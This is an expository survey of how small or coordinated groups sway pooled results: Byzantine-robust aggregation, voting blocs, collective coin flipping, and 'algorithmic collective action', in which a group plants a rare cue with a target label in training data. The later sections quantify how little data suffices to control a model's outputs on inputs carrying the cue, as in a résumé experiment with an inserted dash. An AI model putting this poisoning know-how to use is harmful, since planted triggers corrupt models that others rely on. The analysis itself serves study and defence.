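Practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They divide the squared distance from a rule's result to the honest participants' mean by those participants' own average squared distance from that mean, and measure the rule by the worst possible value of this ratio. If f of n participants are Byzantine, that value is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. With 10 Byzantine participants in 100, this minimum is 0.125, and they prove that the value is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum. Scaling n and f equally leaves f/(n − 2f) unchanged, so a larger pool with the same Byzantine share is no safer.

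These guarantees assume that honest participants outnumber the bad, or Byzantine, ones in every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail when the server samples only some participants. If 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine and the server draws ten per round, only about one round in 250 has a Byzantine majority, but a run of 1,000 rounds has a 98% chance of including at least one. In such a round, no rule that uses only that round's vectors can reliably tell the two groups apart.

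*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules, including the plain average, on real medical data divided among four or six hospitals or regions. With four hospitals, Krum can't tolerate even one attacker. With six participants and one attacker, the plain average lost 8.8 points of performance on breast cancer data, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On skin images, the plain average lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5.

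On heart disease data from four hospitals, the unweighted robust rules did no better overall than the plain average. Much of the loss came from losing honest data. When the largest hospital turned Byzantine, the median lost 19 points because the data from that hospital's real patients was missing, and almost nothing because of the attack itself.

Malkani also tried an attack much like the one-σ example above, in which the attacker stays one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate. Under this attack, the worst-served honest hospital in the heart data lost 9.5 points with the median and almost nothing with the plain average.

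### When most sources are bad

When most sources are bad, no rule can guarantee that a single answer will be close to the truth. If only a fifth of the pool is clean, an attacker can arrange the rest into four groups that each look as genuine as the clean one. *List-decodable* estimation instead returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one of them is close. If the clean share is α, the list needs about 1/α entries, or five in this case.

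Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to adapt filtering to this task. When the sources vary too much in some direction, the algorithm may be unable to determine which end is clean. In that case, it splits the pool into two overlapping parts, so that at least one keeps almost all the clean sources, and works on both. To limit the number of parts, it allows a split only if the squares of their sizes add up to no more than the square of the original size.

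Even the best entry on the list can be some distance from the true mean. For normal data, the smallest error that a list of reasonable length can guarantee is of order σ√(log(1/α)), which grows as the clean share α falls. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the first method that brings one entry much closer to the true mean than this, with a list whose length does not depend on the number of dimensions.

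Somebody still has to choose from the list. A small trusted dataset could settle the choice, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies how to use one alongside a large unreliable dataset. In other cases a choice may not be needed. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) notes that when the pool consists of several real clusters, each is equally valid and the list has to include them all. A minority signal then survives as its own entry, and the list may describe a divided population better than any single average.

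### Honest but unusual sources

The main objection to robust rules is that they can't distinguish a corrupt minority from an honest one that happens to be different. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. Suppose all participants are honest, and about half hold the value +1 while the rest hold −1. The true mean is about 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1.

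The same thing happened with a model trained to recognise handwritten digits. Twenty honest participants held the training data. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different participants held different digits. The plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 90% and the coordinate-by-coordinate median 80%. The robust rules had in effect produced models that recognised only the two or three most common digits.

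*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) makes the objection exact with a proof. Suppose a rule guarantees that its error is at most some multiple of the spread among honest participants, with up to 20 bad participants in 100. Suppose also that 80 participants report 0 and 20 report 1. If the 20 are bad, the honest participants agree perfectly, so their spread is zero and the rule must return 0. The reports are the same if the 20 are honest, so any rule with this guarantee must ignore this unanimous minority and return 0 then too, although the true mean is 0.2.

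Guarding against more bad participants than one expects makes the problem worse. If 5 of 100 participants are bad, the paper's lower bound on the ratio that Bareilles and colleagues use is 0.06 for a rule built to tolerate 5 and 0.46 for one built to tolerate 30.

Large sources can lose influence as well as small ones. In Malkani's tests without an attacker, the median gave a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients about half of its equal share of influence. On the skin images, it did the same to the largest centre, which held 53% of the data, because that centre's updates were the most unusual.

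The objection has several replies, some of which work fairly well. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest *bucketing*, which averages small random groups of participants before applying the robust rule. The group averages are more alike than the individuals, so the rule is less likely to discard any of them. But one bad participant corrupts its whole group's average. With 5 bad participants in 25 and groups of two, up to 5 of the 13 groups are bad.

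Another approach limits the influence of unusual sources without discarding them. *Centred clipping* starts from a guess at the centre, shortens any source's difference from that guess if it exceeds a set length, and averages the results. In the digit experiment it matched the plain average at 98.8%. In Malkani's study it reduced performance very little when every source was honest, but even with clipping, an attack by the largest region in the breast cancer data still lowered performance by 8.7 points.

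Better screening can help too. *FUSE* (2026) studies training that deliberately gives more weight to participants for whom the model performs badly. A screen based on the length of each update rejected 22% to 36% of the honest submissions with the highest loss, and caught only 61% to 69% of the Byzantine ones. The paper's own method rejected at most 10% of those honest submissions and caught 86% to 99.8% of the Byzantine ones. So at least some of the harm to honest minorities comes from crude screening and can be avoided.

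Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to separate minority groups from errors by comparing the gradients of individual examples. A model fits both badly, so a high loss can't distinguish them, but the minority group should get more weight and the errors none. The gradients of a real group tend to point in the same direction and form a cluster, while those of mislabelled or damaged examples are scattered. On a standard set of bird photographs, clustering by gradients recovered the true groups with a score of 0.72 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.39 for clustering by ordinary image features.

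This works because accidental errors scatter. But if a hundred people plant the same false record, their records also form a cluster, which may have the same shape as an honest minority's. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the pool, such as a trusted sample or knowledge of who the sources are.

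## The case that a coordinated minority outweighs its share

A majority vote between two options is the median of a pool of zeros and ones, so its breakdown point is one half. But a group far smaller than half can decide the vote if the other voters are evenly divided. Pessimists about pooling often start from this case, because the share the group needs falls as the pool grows.

### A resolute bloc among indifferent voters

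The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made the argument in 1946, in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*. Let n indifferent voters each choose yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, while a resolute bloc of k further voters all choose yes. Count each yes as +1 and each no as −1. An indifferent vote then has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum of n independent ones has mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and for large n it closely follows a bell curve. The bloc adds k to this sum and loses only if the others' votes come to less than −k. Therefore

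P(the bloc's side wins) ≈ Φ(k/√n),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

| Indifferent voters (n) | Bloc (k) | Bloc's share of all voters | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 98% |

With a hundred times as many voters, the bloc needs only ten times as many members, so the share it needs falls by a factor of ten. Among a billion indifferent voters, a bloc of about 63,000 people, or 0.006%, would win 98% of the time.

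A group of this size shifts an average only about as much as random noise does, which is often too little to matter. But a vote turns any lead, however small, into a complete win.

The bloc's side would have won half of these votes without the bloc. The chance that the bloc decides the outcome is 2Φ(k/√n) − 1, where k is the size of the bloc, n is the number of voters, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 68% for a bloc of 100 among 10,000 voters and 95% for a bloc of 200.

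Penrose also applied this arithmetic to assemblies of countries. One voter's chance of breaking a tie among n others is about 0.8/√n, so quadrupling a country's population halves each citizen's chance of deciding how its delegate votes. To give all citizens equal influence, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the country's population. Germany had about 200 times Malta's population in 2003, so this *square-root rule* would have given it about 14 times Malta's votes. Poland unsuccessfully proposed the rule for the Council of the European Union in 2007.

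The members of Penrose's bloc already want the same thing. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) considers people who may disagree but sign a pact to cast all their votes for whichever option wins a ballot among themselves. If everyone else votes alone, a member's chance of deciding the outcome is highest in a pact of about 1.4√n people, where n is now the total number of voters. With 10,000 voters, that is 140 people, and the pact raises each member's chance from 0.8% to about 5.7%.

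A smaller bloc can also capture the pact itself. If 12 of the pact's 140 members are resolute and everyone else is indifferent, the 12 win the pact's internal ballot about 86% of the time, and the pact wins the main vote about 92% of the time. Twelve people in 10,000 therefore get their way in about 80% of votes, compared with about 55% without the pact.

Coordination gives a minority extra influence only while the other voters stay unorganised. Gelman calculates that if everyone joins a pact, each voter's chance of being decisive drops to about 0.65/√n, from 0.8/√n with no pacts.

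### When the other voters lean

Penrose's argument needs the other voters to be evenly divided on average and independent of one another. Large electorates are rarely either.

If each of the n other voters chooses no with probability 1/2 + m, no is expected to lead yes by 2mn votes. The bloc needs about that many members to have an even chance of winning. That number is a fixed share of the pool, as it was for the bloc facing Condorcet's voters.

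If a million voters lean against the bloc by one percentage point (51% to 49%), the expected lead is 20,000 votes. A bloc of 2,000, which won 98% of the time against an even split, now has practically no chance. It would need 22,000 people to win 98% of the time. The lean outweighs the random variation once 2mn exceeds √n, where m is the lean and n is the number of voters. For a million voters, that takes a lean of only a twentieth of a percentage point.

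Even over many issues, some of which lean its way, the bloc gains little if the lean varies from issue to issue around zero with a standard deviation of five points. The others' lead in a pool of a million is then typically around 100,000 votes in one direction or the other, so the bloc of 2,000 wins Φ(0.02) of the time, or about 50.8%. Its advantage now depends on k/n, its share of the pool, rather than on k/√n.

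Gelman calls the coin-toss model inappropriate for real elections with many voters because their preferences are correlated. Later analysis of election results suggested that fair weights for delegates would grow as roughly the 0.9 power of population, which is nearly proportional, rather than the 0.5 power in Penrose's rule.

So the reply to Penrose is strong for national elections but weaker for votes on which most people have no firm view, such as minor business in a legislature or an online poll about a name. It also assumes that the bloc only votes, but a committed minority can change the lean by persuading other people.

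### Voting rules that resist a bloc better

Perhaps a different rule would withstand a bloc even when everyone else is evenly divided. Computer scientists study this question as *collective coin flipping*, which Ben-Or and Linial (1985) introduced in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*. A group of n players wants to produce one random bit that they can all trust. Each player announces a bit, and a fixed rule turns the n bits into a result. Honest players choose their bits by tossing fair coins. The others belong to a coalition that wants a particular result, and they announce their bits after seeing the honest players' bits.

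The rule should be *balanced*, meaning that yes and no are equally likely when everyone is honest. Without this condition the problem is trivial, because no coalition can change the output of a rule that always returns yes.

If one player tosses the coin for everyone, a coalition that includes that player controls the result. With a simple majority of n players, a coalition of order √n is enough to sway the result, by Penrose's argument. Ben-Or and Linial found considerably more robust rules. One of them divides the players into groups of three and takes the majority in each, then does the same with those results until only one is left. Among 531,441 (3¹²) players, a coalition of 1,458 gets the result it wants 98% of the time under a simple majority and at most 68% of the time under this rule.

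Nesting is vulnerable to a coalition that controls two of the three groups at every level. Such a coalition needs only 2¹², or 4,096, players in the right places to guarantee the result. The same number scattered at random would get the result they wanted about 89% of the time. To guarantee a win under a simple majority, a coalition would need more than half of the players.

Nested threes resist a coalition partly by responding less to every voter, including the honest ones. Gelman notes that when votes are independent coin tosses, a simple majority gives voters more influence on average than any arrangement of pacts, and nested threes are such an arrangement.

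*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) proved a limit on how much a cleverer rule can reduce every player's influence. A player's *influence* is the probability that changing their bit changes the result when everyone else tosses fair coins. In a balanced rule with n players, the influences add up to at least 1, so some player has an influence of at least 1/n. The paper showed that some player always has more, at least on the order of (log n)/n.

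The extra factor of log n reduces the number of players a coalition needs if it recruits them one at a time. Take a *monotone* rule, in which an additional yes vote never turns a yes into a no. Fixing the most influential player's vote at yes raises the chance of a yes by half of that player's influence. The coalition then recruits the most influential player in the remaining rule, and repeats the process. With gains of order (log n)/n, it needs on the order of n/log n players, whereas gains of only about 1/n might require a fixed share of all the players. A coalition of order n/log n can get whichever result it prefers with 99% probability, or any other fixed probability below 1, though the constant multiplying n/log n grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks. The coalition has to be somewhat larger than n/log n for its probability of success to approach 1 as n grows.

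In 1993, Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial nearly matched this limit by proving that some nearly balanced rules resist every coalition up to a size of order n/(log n)². Their proof relied on random choices and gave no practical way to compute such a rule. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) gives one that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

Meka's rule divides the players into small groups, about a dozen players each if there are a million in all. The division passes if at least one group votes yes unanimously. The rule repeats this test with many other divisions of the same players, and the result is yes only if every division passes. With n players, each group has roughly log n members, so a coalition of n/(log n)² players has members in at most about 1 in every log n groups. The coalition can therefore rarely create or break the unanimous yes votes that decide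 the result.

The table below gives each of these sizes as a share of the pool. It uses natural logarithms and omits the unknown constants, so only the trend along each row means much.

| Size of coalition | A million players | A billion | A trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n (enough against a simple majority) | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| n^0.63 (enough against nested threes) | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.004% |
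| n/(log n)² (Ajtai and Linial's rules resist this) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| n/log n (enough against any balanced rule) | 7% | 5% | 4% |

The best possible rule lies somewhere between the last two rows, but nobody knows exactly where. In both rows the share goes to zero, as the pessimists say, but so slowly that a designer could treat it as nearly constant. Much of the square-root danger therefore comes from the majority rule rather than from voting in general.

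Kahn and colleagues' theorem applies to a rule whose result is uncertain before the coalition acts. When a million people lean 51 to 49 against the coalition, the result of a majority vote is practically certain, so the theorem doesn't show that the coalition could change it.

### Sources that can send longer messages

Most sources can give more than one bit. A film rating has five possible values, and a document has an enormous number. Mathematicians call the list of messages a player may send the *alphabet*. When it is large, the coalition can no longer always choose the result.

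Suppose each of 1,000 players draws a random whole number from 0 to 999 and announces it, and the result is yes only if nobody announces zero. If everyone is honest, the chance of a yes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Any one player can force a no by announcing zero. But ten players who want a yes can only avoid announcing zero themselves, which leaves the chance at about 37%.

A 1992 paper by Jean Bourgain and four colleagues claimed that a small coalition can always force the result it wants, but it also contained this kind of example, which disproves the claim. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls noticing the contradiction as a graduate student. In 2004 he published a weaker conjecture, that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two results. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2019), in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective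 Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*, took a first step by proving it for one-bit votes in which each player's coin may have any bias.

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) settled the conjecture in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*. They proved that for every yes-or-no rule over a finite alphabet of any size, some coalition of order n/√(log n) can force one of the two results with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

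They first reduce the problem to monotone rules and then build the coalition step by step:

1. Look for a player who can lower the chance of a yes by at least δ, where δ is a small constant times √(log n)/n. Fix that player's message at its lowest value, and repeat.
2. The chance of a yes can't fall below zero, so this ends after at most 1/δ steps, which is of order n/√(log n). If the chance has become negligible by then, the players recruited so far can force a no.
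3. Otherwise, nobody left can lower the chance by δ, so the remaining players' separate effects add up to less than nδ. From an earlier theorem by Hamed Hatami, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani derive that a total this small implies a coalition of at most about √n players that can force a yes.

Friedgut then improved the bound to order n/log n, the same as for one-bit votes, with a simpler proof that ChatGPT produced after he suggested which tools to try. In the proof, each player hypothetically drops out with a small probability ρ and sends an extreme message, either the highest or the lowest. As the mix of extreme messages shifts from all lowest to all highest, the chance of a yes can rise by at most 1 in total, so at some point it must be rising slowly. At that point the players' combined influence is at most 1/ρ, which is low, and a small set of players can nearly force one of the results.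 Adding roughly ρn players who send the extreme message favouring that result turns the hypothetical mix into a real coalition. Choosing ρ of order 1/log n keeps both groups small enough for the bound.

Someone designing a rule can make use of the fact that a small group can force only one result. If that result is a no, as in the example with zeros, and a no means that nothing happens, the group can block action but can't force it. This is an old argument for vetoes, but it is much weaker when inaction is dangerous.

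### Voting after everyone else

In these theorems, the coalition's members choose their messages after all the other inputs are fixed. Real voters can seldom do that, so the danger in practice may be smaller than the theorems imply, depending on the rule.

Under a monotone rule, a coalition gains nothing from seeing the other votes, because a member who wants a yes can never do better than to vote yes. A simultaneous secret ballot therefore does not protect a majority vote from a bloc. The lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) show that bribing on the order of √n of the n voters is enough to bias a majority without seeing any ballots.

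Under other rules, a player's influence can depend heavily on when they vote. Suppose the result is yes whenever the number of yes votes is odd. A player who votes last, after seeing the other votes, decides the result every time. If the same player has to vote without seeing the others, they can't change the odds at all, as long as at least one other player votes by tossing a fair coin.

A coalition is more dangerous if it can also choose its members during the vote. In *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Park describe an earlier proof that, for one-bit votes, no rule can then tolerate a coalition of larger order than √n, which a simple majority already tolerates. Ajtai and Linial's rule therefore loses its advantage over simple majority, and anyone relying on a rule like theirs would have to prevent bribers from watching a running count and approaching people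 who haven't voted yet.

Holding several rounds helps against a coalition whose membership is fixed in advance, because its members can't see what honest players will send in later rounds. Filmus and colleagues cite protocols that withstand any fixed share of bad players below one half. With long messages, the number of rounds hardly grows with the number of players, n. It is a constant plus the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1, and that number is at most five for any realistic pool. However, these protocols only have to produce a fair coin toss. The honest players have no opinions, so the result doesn't have to follow what most of them want, as it must in an election or a pooled estimate.

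## The case that a distinctive signal meets no competition

A language model makes a separate prediction for each *context*, the text that comes before the next token. A small group of sources therefore only has to outweigh the sources that supplied competing text for the same context, whereas a coalition in a vote has to outweigh everyone on the other side because there is only one result.

### Weights that depend on the context

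Each time token y follows context x in the training text, the loss grows by −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gave y. For each context, the average loss is lowest when p(y|x) equals the share of cases in which y followed x. Text without x doesn't enter this calculation. A model that fits its data perfectly therefore stores a huge number of conditional patterns rather than one average of everything.

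Suppose that group i wrote a share wᵢ of the text, that context x has frequency Pᵢ(x) in its writing, and that y follows x there with probability Pᵢ(y|x). By Bayes' rule, the best prediction is

P(y|x) = Σ vᵢ(x) × Pᵢ(y|x), with vᵢ(x) = wᵢPᵢ(x) / Σ wⱼPⱼ(x).

This is still a weighted average of the groups, but the weight vᵢ(x) depends on how well each group fits the context. Take a group that wrote 1% of the text and a cue that is 100 times likelier in its writing than in everyone else's. When the cue appears, the group's weight rises from 1% to

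(0.01 × 100)/(0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 50%.

A second cue of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise it to 99%.

Counting documents gives the same answer. Suppose the group writes 10,000 documents in a pool of a million and uses the cue in 1,000 of them. If 0.1% of the other 990,000 documents also contain the cue, that adds 990, so about half the documents with the cue come from the group. The table shows the group's weight when the cue appears, as the pool grows and the group's documents stay fixed.

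| Documents in the pool | Cue in 0.1% of the others | Cue in 0.001% of the others | Cue in none of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 million | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| 100 million | 1% | 50% | 100% |

Adding documents dilutes the group's signal only if those documents contain the cue. In the last column, none of the added documents do, so for an ideal predictor the signal doesn't wash out, however small the group's share of the documents becomes.

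The cue doesn't increase the group's total influence, though. In the pool of a million, the group has a weight of about 50% in the 1,990 documents with the cue and 0.9% in the rest, which still averages 1% overall.

Real networks rarely encounter the same long context twice, so they have to predict from contexts they treat as similar. If a network groups a cue with other odd symbols, the cue may not act as a unique signal, even if it looks unique to a person.

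### A theorem on planted signals

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee for classifiers, the programs that assign a label to each input. Their work started the study of algorithmic collective action, the technique that Solanki and colleagues later tested against private training. Members of a group add a signal, such as a hidden watermark, to their own inputs and change the labels to a target label. The group's success S is the probability that the trained model gives the target label to an ordinary input once somebody adds the signal to it. Four quantities determine the guarantee:

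- α is the group's share of the data.
- ξ is the *uniqueness* of the signal, an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already carries it. (Confusingly, a more distinctive signal has a lower ξ.)
- Δ is the gap, the most by which any rival label beats the target label among ordinary inputs that carry the signal. If one of these inputs always has the same rival label, Δ is 1.
- ε is the learner's *suboptimality*. At each input with the signal, the model picks the likeliest label under probabilities that may differ from the true ones by up to ε. (It is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.)

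For ε below one half, the bound is

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) × ξ.

The proof is short for a perfect learner (ε = 0). Let C(x) be the frequency of input x in the group's data and B(x) its frequency in ordinary data. At an input with the signal, the group contributes αC(x) to the target label, and ordinary data favour a rival label by at most (1 − α)B(x)Δ. The learner can therefore miss the target label only where C(x) is at most ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × B(x). Over all such inputs, the B(x) sum to at most ξ, so the total failure rate is at most ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

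With a perfect learner and the worst possible gap of 1, the bound becomes 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ, the form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of how predictions affect what they predict. For a group with 0.5% of the data, (1 − α)/α is 199. If one ordinary input in 10,000 carries the signal, success is at least 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or 98%. If 5% of ordinary inputs carry it, the bound is 1 − 9.95, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% success, a group would need about 0.1% of the data if it used the rarer signal, or about 33% if it used the more common one.

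These sizes are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. If the signal makes every input identical, the group wins as soon as its examples outnumber the ordinary ones with a rival label. This requires 4.8% of the data for the common signal and about 0.01% for the rare one.

An imperfect learner weakens the guarantee only a little. With the rare signal and a gap of 1, an ε of 0.1 lowers it from 98% to 97.5%, and even an ε of 0.4 leaves it at 90%. But this depends on how ε is measured. The 2023 conference version measured it over the whole dataset, while a 2024 revision measures it at each input that carries the signal. A model that ignored a 0.5% group could still be within 0.5% of optimal over the whole dataset, so the revised theorem has to assume that training has already fitted the rare inputs. This assumption can fail for a long time, as it did for Bachoc and colleagues' networks,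 which took about 60 passes through the data to start learning a rare class.

A signal can also take many forms, some harder to plant than others. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) proved a version for finite datasets in which the guarantee rises in steps, as a growing group becomes large enough to plant one form of the signal after another. They also found that the number of people in the group matters, not just their share of the data, because a larger group can estimate more accurately how ordinary data will counteract the signal and choose a better strategy. They conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

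### A dash in a résumé

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to label freelancers' résumés with IT skills. Members of the group inserted an unusual small dash after every 20th word and changed the label to a chosen skill. Altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés was enough to consistently control the model's output on new résumés containing the dash. Spacing the dashes anywhere from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference, which fits the theory because the spacing didn't change how rare the dash was in ordinary résumés.

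Longer training made the group more successful. The theory also predicts this, because a better-trained model fits rare inputs more closely. The result gives some reason to doubt that better models will be harder to influence.

Many people can edit their text but not the label that a company attaches to it. A group in this position can add the signal only to examples that already have the target label. If every ordinary input has at least a probability p of carrying that label, the guarantee for a perfect learner is

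S > 1 − (1 − p)ξ/(pα).

For the rare signal, a 0.5% group with p = 10% is guaranteed success above 82%, but with p = 1% the guarantee disappears. In the experiment, the group had to mark about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. The model then included the skill in its list but did not reliably rank it first. When Hardt and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the group controlled the top answer far more often, because random labels weaken the patterns that compete with the planted one.

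### The choice of training method

Developers who want a model to work well for minorities often give more weight to examples that it gets wrong. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, showed that this can also help a group that plants a signal. One such method trains a weak model first, multiplies the weight of its mistakes by λ and then trains again. If the first model gets a fraction q of all examples wrong and a fraction r of the group's examples, the group's effective share is

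α × (λr + 1 − r)/(λq + 1 − q).

For example, suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and λ is 20. If the first model is wrong on 90% of the group's examples and 10% of all examples, the group's effective share is 6.2%.

The same method weakens a large group, because the first model learns the group's signal and makes few mistakes on it. On CIFAR-10, where the group changed pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the method helped groups that made up less than about 10% of the data and hurt larger ones.

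Another reweighting method repeatedly shifts its emphasis between parts of the data. Under this method, the group's success swung between almost none and almost complete from one training pass to the next, even when the group controlled 30% of the training data. When the researchers kept the version of the model that was most accurate on a separate set of examples without the signal, success fell to zero. Under ordinary training, however, the proportion of signal-carrying examples in the separate set had little effect, so keeping that set clean may offer little defence there.

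Networks also tend to learn simple patterns and overlook complicated ones. Ben-Dov and colleagues argue that a pattern the algorithm overlooks is effectively absent from ordinary data, so a group can use it as if it were unique. If so, counting how often a phrase occurs in a corpus may underestimate how distinctive it is to a particular model.

### Careless members and rival groups

Members still need to coordinate on a distinctive signal, since different cues don't reinforce one another. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment, in which members were supposed to insert a curly bracket after every 20th word, but had some members use the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. For a group with 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when many members got both the character and the label wrong. Mistakes in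 the text alone reduced success much less.

A group of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so its careless members must have done harm. This makes sense if the network treats odd characters similarly, because wrong characters with random labels would then compete with the planted signal in contexts where ordinary résumés provide no data.

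Deliberate rivals can also weaken a signal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports cases where a second group acting simultaneously cut the first group's effectiveness by as much as 75%. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) gave a bound on a group's effectiveness for any number of groups. The bound falls as other groups' data land on the same signal more often and as the combined size of groups with a different target grows.

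Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) analyzed groups of equal size in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. Four groups that each hold 0.25% of the data count as a single group of 1% if they attach the same label to the same cue. If they use separate cues, each counts for only 0.25%. If they attach different labels to the same cue, none has any guarantee.

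The researchers checked their bound on models trained with synthetic and US census data. Boosted decision trees met it in all 60 configurations and logistic regression, a simpler method, in 58. However, in 17 of the 60 the bound was too low to rule anything out, which weakens this support. The guarantees can also be very conservative. In one simulation with two million records, a group needed more than 30,000 members to be guaranteed even 10% success.

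Battiloro and colleagues also point out that planting a new association is easier than removing an old one. A group can plant its signal on inputs that hardly anyone else produces, but to break an existing association it has to overcome all the ordinary data that support it. This gets harder as the share of people outside the group grows.

### Finding one person in an average

Even a plain average can preserve a distinctive source's signal if it covers enough separate quantities. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 100,000 independent genetic markers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A laboratory publishes only the average of each marker over the 1,000 people. One person changes each average by 0.001, while the averages typically differ from zero by about 0.03 by chance. You can't tell from any single marker whether a given person took part.

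Now take that person's own markers t₁, t₂ and so on, multiply each by the published average Aⱼ for the same marker, and add up the products:

T = Σ tⱼAⱼ.

If the person is in the pool, each average contains tⱼ/1,000. Multiplying by tⱼ gives 1/1,000, because tⱼ² is always 1, so over 100,000 markers the person adds 100 to T. The other people's contributions are as likely to be positive as negative. They add a variance of about 1/1,000 per marker, for a total variance of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. If the person is not in the pool, T is centered on zero with the same standard deviation. A cutoff at 50 gives the wrong answer less than once in a million cases.

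With n people and d markers, one person's trace is d/n and the noise is √(d/n), so the trace exceeds the noise by a factor of √(d/n). Adding people washes out the trace if the number of markers stays the same. With a million people and 100,000 markers, the trace would be 0.1 and the noise 0.32. With 100 million markers, the person would be as easy to find as among 1,000 people with 100,000 markers.

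Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that this kind of test works on real DNA and can detect a person who contributed less than 0.1% of a mixture. The US National Institutes of Health responded by ending public access to averages from genetic studies. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that tracing can succeed even if the published averages contain errors and the investigator has only one other person's data for comparison. Real markers are neither independent nor evenly split, so an investigator needs more of them than the simple calculation would give. Differential privacy guards against such tracing.

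The person's markers work like a cue, since only someone who already has them can find the trace. However, the test detects information about a source, not influence on a decision. Removing that person's data would change the published averages a doctor uses by at most 0.001.

### When the cue is absent

Hardt and colleagues likewise measure success only on inputs that carry the signal. Their theorem doesn't imply that a group can change how the model treats a résumé without the dash. In the mixture example, the group's weight in contexts without the cue is 0.9%, slightly less than its share of the text. To change ordinary predictions, the group would have to use a cue that ordinary inputs contain, where its data would compete with everyone else's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that controlling a prediction doesn't by itself get a group what it wants, such as higher pay.

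A cue can be an ordinary question as well as a strange symbol. If only twelve web pages discuss a small company and its owners wrote ten of them, the owners' pages would have most of the influence on the answer to an ordinary question about the company. Millions of documents are relevant to a question about religion, so Scott Alexander's essays would have little effect on the answer unless the prompt named him or resembled his writing.

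## Do the errors scatter or agree?

The argument that many sources wash out a minority signal holds only if the sources' errors are independent. If the errors tend even slightly in the same direction, there is a limit to how accurate the average can get, and adding sources doesn't raise it.

### The cost of a small correlation

Suppose that each source's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is then made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing this total by n² gives

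variance of the mean = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. It is as if each error had a part specific to its source and a part common to all the sources, and averaging cancels only the source-specific part.

The variance would be σ²/n with n independent sources, so the correlated pool is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources, which is always less than 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a hundred sources are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, a thousand to 91, and a billion to slightly less than 100. Few people would notice a correlation of 0.01 between two sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

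A minority of sources can by itself limit how much averaging helps. If a tenth of the sources share the same error and the rest err independently, the shared error enters the mean with a weight of 0.1. The variance of the mean then never falls below 0.01σ², where σ² is the variance of a single source's error, so the pool is worth at most 100 independent sources. This holds even if the shared error is too high on one question and too low on the next.

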